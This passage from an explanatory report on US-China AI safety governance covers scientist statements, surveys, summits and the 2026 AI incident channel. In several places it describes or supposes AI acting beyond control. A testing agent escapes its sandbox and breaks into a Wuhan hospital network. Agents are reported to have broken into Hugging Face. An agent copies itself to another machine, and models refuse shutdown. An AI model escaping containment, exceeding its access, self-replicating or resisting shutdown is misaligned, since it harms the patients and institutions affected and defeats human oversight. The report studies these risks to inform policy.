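Some evidence of agreement comes from outside the dialogues. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that year's World AI Conference that AI might escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The conference is China's main official AI conference, and participants did not have to accept a premise about extreme risk to attend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng in its author list. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had contributors from Chinese institutions, lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority. It is easier to agree that a danger deserves research than to agree on a rule, because scientists who think the danger unlikely can still want to know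 more about it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the American campaign group that organised the 2023 pause letter, published a much blunter text. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

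More than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed by the time The Decoder published *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The institute's website later listed about 134,000 signatures. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin reportedly signed too. If they did, some leading Chinese scientists are willing to support a ban as well as red lines. But both men helped found the dialogues, so their signatures are weak evidence that support has spread in China.

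The first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, which is stricter than agreeing that it can be. A company in a hurry might not use a reliable method even if one existed, so the scientists would also need confidence in the developers and in whoever supervises them. The statement does not specify who would measure the consensus, or whether it would have to include both Chinese and American scientists.

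The second condition raises a similar problem, because "the public" could mean the citizens of one country or of all countries. People in China and the United States feel very differently about AI, so developers might meet the condition in one country long before in the other.

Someone could reasonably support the Beijing red lines but reject this ban, because the red lines forbid particular abilities while the ban forbids a level of intelligence. A fairly simple hacking program could cross a red line while being far from superintelligent. Under the red lines alone, developers could also continue towards superintelligence as long as each system stayed within them.

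Another appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Its website carries supporting comments from Bengio, Russell and Zeng Yi. At the start of December, governments were still far from such an agreement.

### Comparing what leaders and institutions say

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), Akash Wasil and Tim Durgin looked beyond joint statements to what prominent people in each country had said separately. They searched in Chinese for the usual term for AGI, then for related terms such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐). They preferred statements by officials, senior academics and government advisers. For the United States, they concentrated on policymakers and testimony to bodies such as Congress.

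Some people in both China and the United States have worried about AGI, an intelligence explosion and systems that escape human control. Zhang Ya-Qin compared AI to nuclear technology and said that if humanity had the choice, it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. US Representative Don Beyer said that Congress could not ignore even a one in a thousand chance of human extinction.

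Two of the seven Chinese quotations about safety refer to politically forbidden or "unhealthy" content, but none of the five American ones mention anything similar.

But Wasil and Durgin included only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They say they were not trying to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. Someone using the same method could combine Gao Wen's remark that human-level AI is distant with similar remarks by American sceptics, and conclude that experts in both countries are not worried. The collection shows that influential people on both sides have these fears, which some Americans had denied, but it can't show how common the fears are. The American half also relies partly on Bengio's US Senate testimony, though he works in Canada.

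*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) has the same limitation. It was published by MIRI, which campaigns for a treaty with China, and it quotes Li Qiang's 2025 call for a global framework "as soon as possible" along with other statements that suggest China wants to cooperate. A collection of Chinese complaints about American hegemony would give a very different impression.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared the two countries more systematically in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its own people. Researchers went through each text line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance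 method they discussed. Two of them graded how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about the system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing in different groups |
| Moderate | Fragile systems; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; registration; watermarks; testing |
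| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; trial schemes |

Agreement is strongest on ordinary product quality, which matters less for superintelligence. The moderate grade for "dangerous capabilities", the important category, averages very different levels of agreement. Agreement was fairly strong on chemical and biological weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about AI copying itself and evading human control in the Chinese documents, but far more in the American ones.

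Even when the two sides shared a worry, they could test for it differently. CAICT checked whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much more a terrorist could do with the model than with the internet alone. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing direct questions but fail the American one by helping with each step of a plan separately.

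The United States and China both had a form of registration for AI, but for different systems. American companies had to notify the government about very powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if the public never used them. Chinese companies had to register services that could influence public opinion, which would include a weak chatbot with millions of users.

These results are now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and much of that material came from Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. China has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework since the documents were collected, and the latest discusses models that refuse to shut down. Repeating the comparison today might show that the gap on loss of control has narrowed or even reversed in federal documents, though American companies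 would still discuss the subject at length. Saad Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, so this comparison is not fully independent of them.

In a newer comparison, Zhang and colleagues see rules converging on safety policies that tie precautions to dangerous capabilities. The EU's code of practice, California's law and China's framework all cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The duties are much less alike. California requires large developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, whereas China's framework is only guidance.

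### Asking researchers and students

Documents reveal little about what ordinary researchers believe. The best-known direct comparison dates from 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The typical answer was 28 years (about 2044) among those who took their first degree in China and 76 years (about 2092) among those who took theirs in the United States.

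Researchers educated in China expected very capable AI much sooner than those educated in the United States, contrary to the common view that Americans are more anxious about AI than Chinese people are. But the survey took place six years before ChatGPT's release, and it classified people by where they had studied, so a Peking University graduate who worked at Google counted as Chinese.

Grace and others asked similar questions of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2047, and the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5%. These figures combine all countries, so they don't show whether Chinese and American researchers agree about the danger.

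In April 2024 Nick Corvino and a colleague, both then at Peking University, surveyed 1,028 students there and at Tsinghua. About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and about 85% thought the government should regulate it. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and natural disasters. Yet about 61% thought AI would not be developed safely unless the United States and China cooperated.

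These students study at the universities where Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Huang Tiejun teach, but most seem less alarmed than these professors. Many were not studying AI, however. American adults also rarely chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction in a 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities. On this point, the Chinese and American public may have agreed more with each other than with the scientists who sign statements.

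There appears to be no recent survey in which experts in China and the West answered the same questions about superintelligence. Such a survey would be fairly cheap to run, since thousands of researchers in each publish at the main AI conferences. Until someone runs one, claims that "Chinese experts" worry more or less than Western ones depend on which experts the speaker has in mind.

### Asking the public the same question

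Pollsters have asked people in China and the United States the same questions, mostly about the AI products people already use. In a spring 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In October 2025 Edelman, a public relations firm, found that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans.

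The gap is too large to be a quirk of one survey, but it is less clear what it means. Online polls in China mostly reach city dwellers with above-average education, and some people may hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. Chinese respondents may also be thinking of an app that has made their lives easier, while Americans may be thinking of losing their jobs. Neither question mentions superintelligence, and someone who trusts a translation app may still oppose building AI that nobody can switch off.

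In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults and found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe and controllable, or none at all. The institute campaigns for this policy, and few people would reject the phrase "until it is proven safe". A Chinese poll with the same wording would show whether people who like today's AI are also willing to wait for superhuman AI.

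### Danger, likelihood, timing and remedy

Leading scientists in China and the West agree that AI could escape human control and that the result could be catastrophic. Their joint statements are much vaguer about how likely this is. According to the IDAIS statement from Beijing, unsafe AI "may" pose existential risks "within our lifetimes". That wording is consistent with Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, but also with an estimate of one in a thousand.

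The IDAIS scientists in Venice wrote that AI matching or surpassing human intelligence was likely in the coming decades and that many experts thought it imminent, and they asked governments to prepare for either possibility. Huang Tiejun, who signed in Beijing, has for years expected AGI around 2045, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Amodei expects dangerous swarms of agents within a year. There may be time to build the stronger shields Huang prefers to a slowdown if his timeline is right, but Amodei's leaves hardly any time to design them.

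Experts who agree on the danger and when it will arrive can still want different remedies, and may mean different things by control. Zhang Bo said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary, because neural networks are so hard to direct. But he has also argued that a truly intelligent machine can't completely obey people and needs some freedom and initiative. Russell wants a machine that always leaves its off switch working, and a system with the freedom Zhang Bo describes might not do that.

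Chinese scientists and Chinese companies could disagree about open-weight models. The London signatories wanted developers to delay releasing models with advanced hacking abilities, especially open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are in effect asking Chinese companies to hold back the kind of release that has most helped them compete with the United States.

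## What the two governments have agreed

The Chinese and American governments have agreed to much less than the scientists in the dialogues asked for. They have acknowledged that AI could be catastrophic, affirmed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and promised to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents. None of this is legally binding, and much of it consists of a few lines in each government's account of a summit.

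### From Bletchley to Lima

On 1 November 2023, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the sources of risk. This is probably still the clearest acknowledgement of the control problem that both governments have signed. It commits them to study the risks together but sets no limits on any AI system. China did not sign the ministerial statement at the next summit, in Seoul, and the United States refused to sign the statement at the following summit, in Paris.

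Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI*, 2023). Researchers at Tsinghua University suggested an agenda in *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, translated by the American think tank CSIS. They saw some consensus on the basic principles of military AI, but expected more from subjects such as fighting crime and terrorism.

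The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. The two sides published separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, thinks the meeting made AI a standing item in talks between the governments. That seems overstated, since the governments did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

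Biden and Xi reached one specific understanding, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary included the same point. Neither government had announced any plan to give AI that decision, so they gave up little by agreeing. They also remain free to use AI to detect an attack or advise a president. A person with full control of the decision could still make a terrible one if an AI system reported incoming missiles that did not exist.

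### Beijing, May 2026

When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term, Xi listed AI among the subjects on which the two countries could work together. According to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025), it was unclear how the White House had responded.

Four days after the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had agreed there to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' general accounts of the summit and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", because Washington promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine.

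Before the summit, scholars at Fudan University asked in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) whether the leaders could get beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management. The two governments' agreement to talk was still procedural. Asia Times (2026) reported that by July some Chinese commentators were saying the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

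### Two accounts of September

A week before Xi's visit to Washington, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), or "What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", retells the story. That spring, during the conflict with Iran, intelligence analysts at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to help assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it did not hold up. CNN relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

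Huxiu, a Chinese business site, suggests that this story led to the talks that opened in New York two days later. Neither government has made that connection. The CNN report cannot have prompted the dialogue, because the leaders had agreed to it in May, but officials may have known about the near miss long before the public did.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Lianhe Zaobao reported that they discussed a way to notify each other of major AI incidents that threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the teams had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. The White House and the Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue on 26 September, after it had met once.

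The table compares the two announcements. The American wording is from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from the passage that China Economic Net reprinted.

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话, "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
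| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits (人工智能相关风险和惠益) |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | In November |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents (人工智能事件的沟通渠道) |

The two are almost identical apart from the name, since SI here just means AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's Foreign Ministry did not confirm this, and replied that it "respects the US side's wording".

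The two governments can agree on exact wording when they want to. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the wider relationship as based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, the American text read "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", which matches the three Chinese terms in Caixin's report of the consensus.

The Chinese word for "incident", *shijian* (事件), covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Chinese has a narrower word for accidents, *shigu* (事故). The English word is as broad as *shijian*, so it is unclear from the texts whether the channel is for accidents, attacks or both.

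The two leaders described the subject differently. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI's development was "always under human control". Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China's position was the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After the summit, he said that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that he was not looking to open its technology to China, CBS News reported.

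On 28 September a foreign journalist asked Guo whether China was giving up its broader plans for governing AI, since the new arrangement looked more like the limited, safety-only approach that Washington prefers. Guo did not answer directly. According to Sputnik, he repeated that the UN should be the main channel for global governance and that China was also willing to talk to the United States. The question was reasonable, because China's own initiatives are mostly about access to AI and the right to develop it, and the September text covers neither.

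Putting the dialogue under the trade talks has the advantage that Bessent and He already meet often and can reach their leaders quickly. But neither is a specialist in AI or military crises, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the dialogue. They have at least kept it apart from the dispute over chips. According to Huxiu, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls were not on the agenda.

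### What the incident channel still needs

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems.

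Without a threshold, officials would have far too much to report. Huxiu cites CLTR, a British research organisation that recorded 306 cases of AI acting outside its operators' control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Most of these presumably threatened nobody abroad. Huxiu reports that the two governments have not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and that China does not want Washington to define this alone.

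Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The channel would also need technical staff, and whether it survived a crisis would depend on how it protected sensitive information. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

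The staff must also be allowed to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China's account of the September summit includes a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. The memorandum might help if an AI incident involved armed forces.

### An agent in a hospital network

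Suppose an American company is testing an agent that looks for weaknesses in software. The agent escapes its test environment and enters the network of a hospital in Wuhan, where it copies patient records and locks the system that schedules operations.

The hospital would probably notice the intrusion first, but it could not easily tell whether the intruder was a runaway agent, a criminal gang or an American intelligence agency, especially if the agent had gone through rented servers in a third country. The company's logs could show whether its agent was responsible, but someone would have to read them before anyone knew to send a warning through the channel. OpenAI says it took until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, to find that its agents had probably carried out the break-in at Hugging Face.

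The company would then need a reason to tell Washington. It might argue that California's 24-hour reporting rule did not apply because a locked scheduling system posed no imminent risk to life. Even a report made under that state law would still have to reach whoever runs the channel. Federal officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to call Beijing. Chan's example of a serious incident is an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, Washington might call about the cancelled operations but not about the copied records, although an earlier call about the records could have prevented the cancellations.

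The message would have to be useful without giving away too much. The hospital needs to know which servers to block, which accounts the agent has stolen and how to recognise its activity. It may also need to know which weakness the agent used. But the same weakness could exist in thousands of other hospitals, including American ones, and Chinese intelligence could exploit it before anyone fixed it. Washington might tell the hospital what to block and give details of the weakness to the software's maker, but the two governments would do better to agree on this procedure in advance.

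Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could also call it an accident. China's minister of state security has already named American models among the dangers to Chinese networks, while Bessent says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. An offer to stop the agent at once and let Chinese specialists examine some of the logs would be more convincing than an apology.

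The case is harder if the agent runs on an open-weight model. A criminal in Brazil could download a Chinese model and use it to attack a hospital in Ohio, and the model's developer might learn of the attack from the news. In that case China could not warn the United States, but it could still use the channel to help show that it was not responsible.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". An exchange about testing would go beyond anything in the September announcements.

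Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on remote access to chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries had opposed. According to the Chinese government's account, reported by Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account also includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which noted that Washington had not yet published its own account.

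Trump's public remarks at the summit were looser and did not commit him to a particular safeguard. He said of SI that "we have to watch it", and that it had "some bad elements" and was "almost completely good", VOA reported. He accepts some need for care but still opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

Bessent made the most concrete claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, so the public has only one side's spoken account of it. Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's claim but does not mention the military.

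Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version would cover a ship's defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles and a small drone that chooses its own target, but the second might not cover either.

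"Involved" is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed for nuclear weapons, because a tired officer who approves every recommendation in two seconds is still involved. People were involved throughout the Chinese cargo ship incident, and they still sent up aircraft because of a chatbot's mistake. A second person with enough time and authority to question the report prevented the boarding.

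Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He wants the two countries to work out concrete scenarios in which an AI error could start or widen a war. They could use those scenarios to decide which actions need human approval and what the person approving them must be able to check.

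It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. China's Commerce Ministry had promised it before the end of the month, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen with Bessent present, but neither the Global Times report nor Reuters' account of his interview mentions a separate session. As of the start of December, the next scheduled occasion was the mid-December G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Reuters expected them to address tariffs and the trade truce there.

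### How much these steps change

Supporters can point out that Trump has accepted a bilateral channel for AI incidents even though he rejects international regulation of AI, and that his officials have held at least one session of a dialogue that lapsed after one meeting under Biden. The channel addresses a danger that already exists. If a similar false report led to an actual boarding, or an AI agent damaged a hospital, a quick and credible explanation could prevent retaliation. To set up the channel properly, both governments would also have to learn more about what happens inside their own companies, and they would need that knowledge for any stricter agreement later.

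Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on at present. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November either, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. Chinese state media have been warmer. According to Lianhe Zaobao, a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV wrote that the two countries must fight "side by side" against misuse and loss of control.

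The opposing argument is that the two countries could do everything they have announced while their companies build superintelligence as fast as they can. Nothing they have agreed limits the size or capability of a model, requires developers to prove that a system is safe, or lets either government inspect the other's laboratories. A warning might also come too late if a system can outwit the people trying to stop it.

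The channel might also miss the incidents that reveal most about superintelligence. If an agent in a Californian or Beijing laboratory copied itself to another machine and its developers caught it within an hour, the incident would harm nobody abroad, and a threshold based on serious damage would not require anyone to report it. Airlines report near misses as well as crashes because the same fault may cause a crash next time. If Washington and Beijing agreed to exchange reports of near misses, even without technical details, each would learn whether the other's developers were also losing control of their systems and would have some evidence for deciding whether to slow down.
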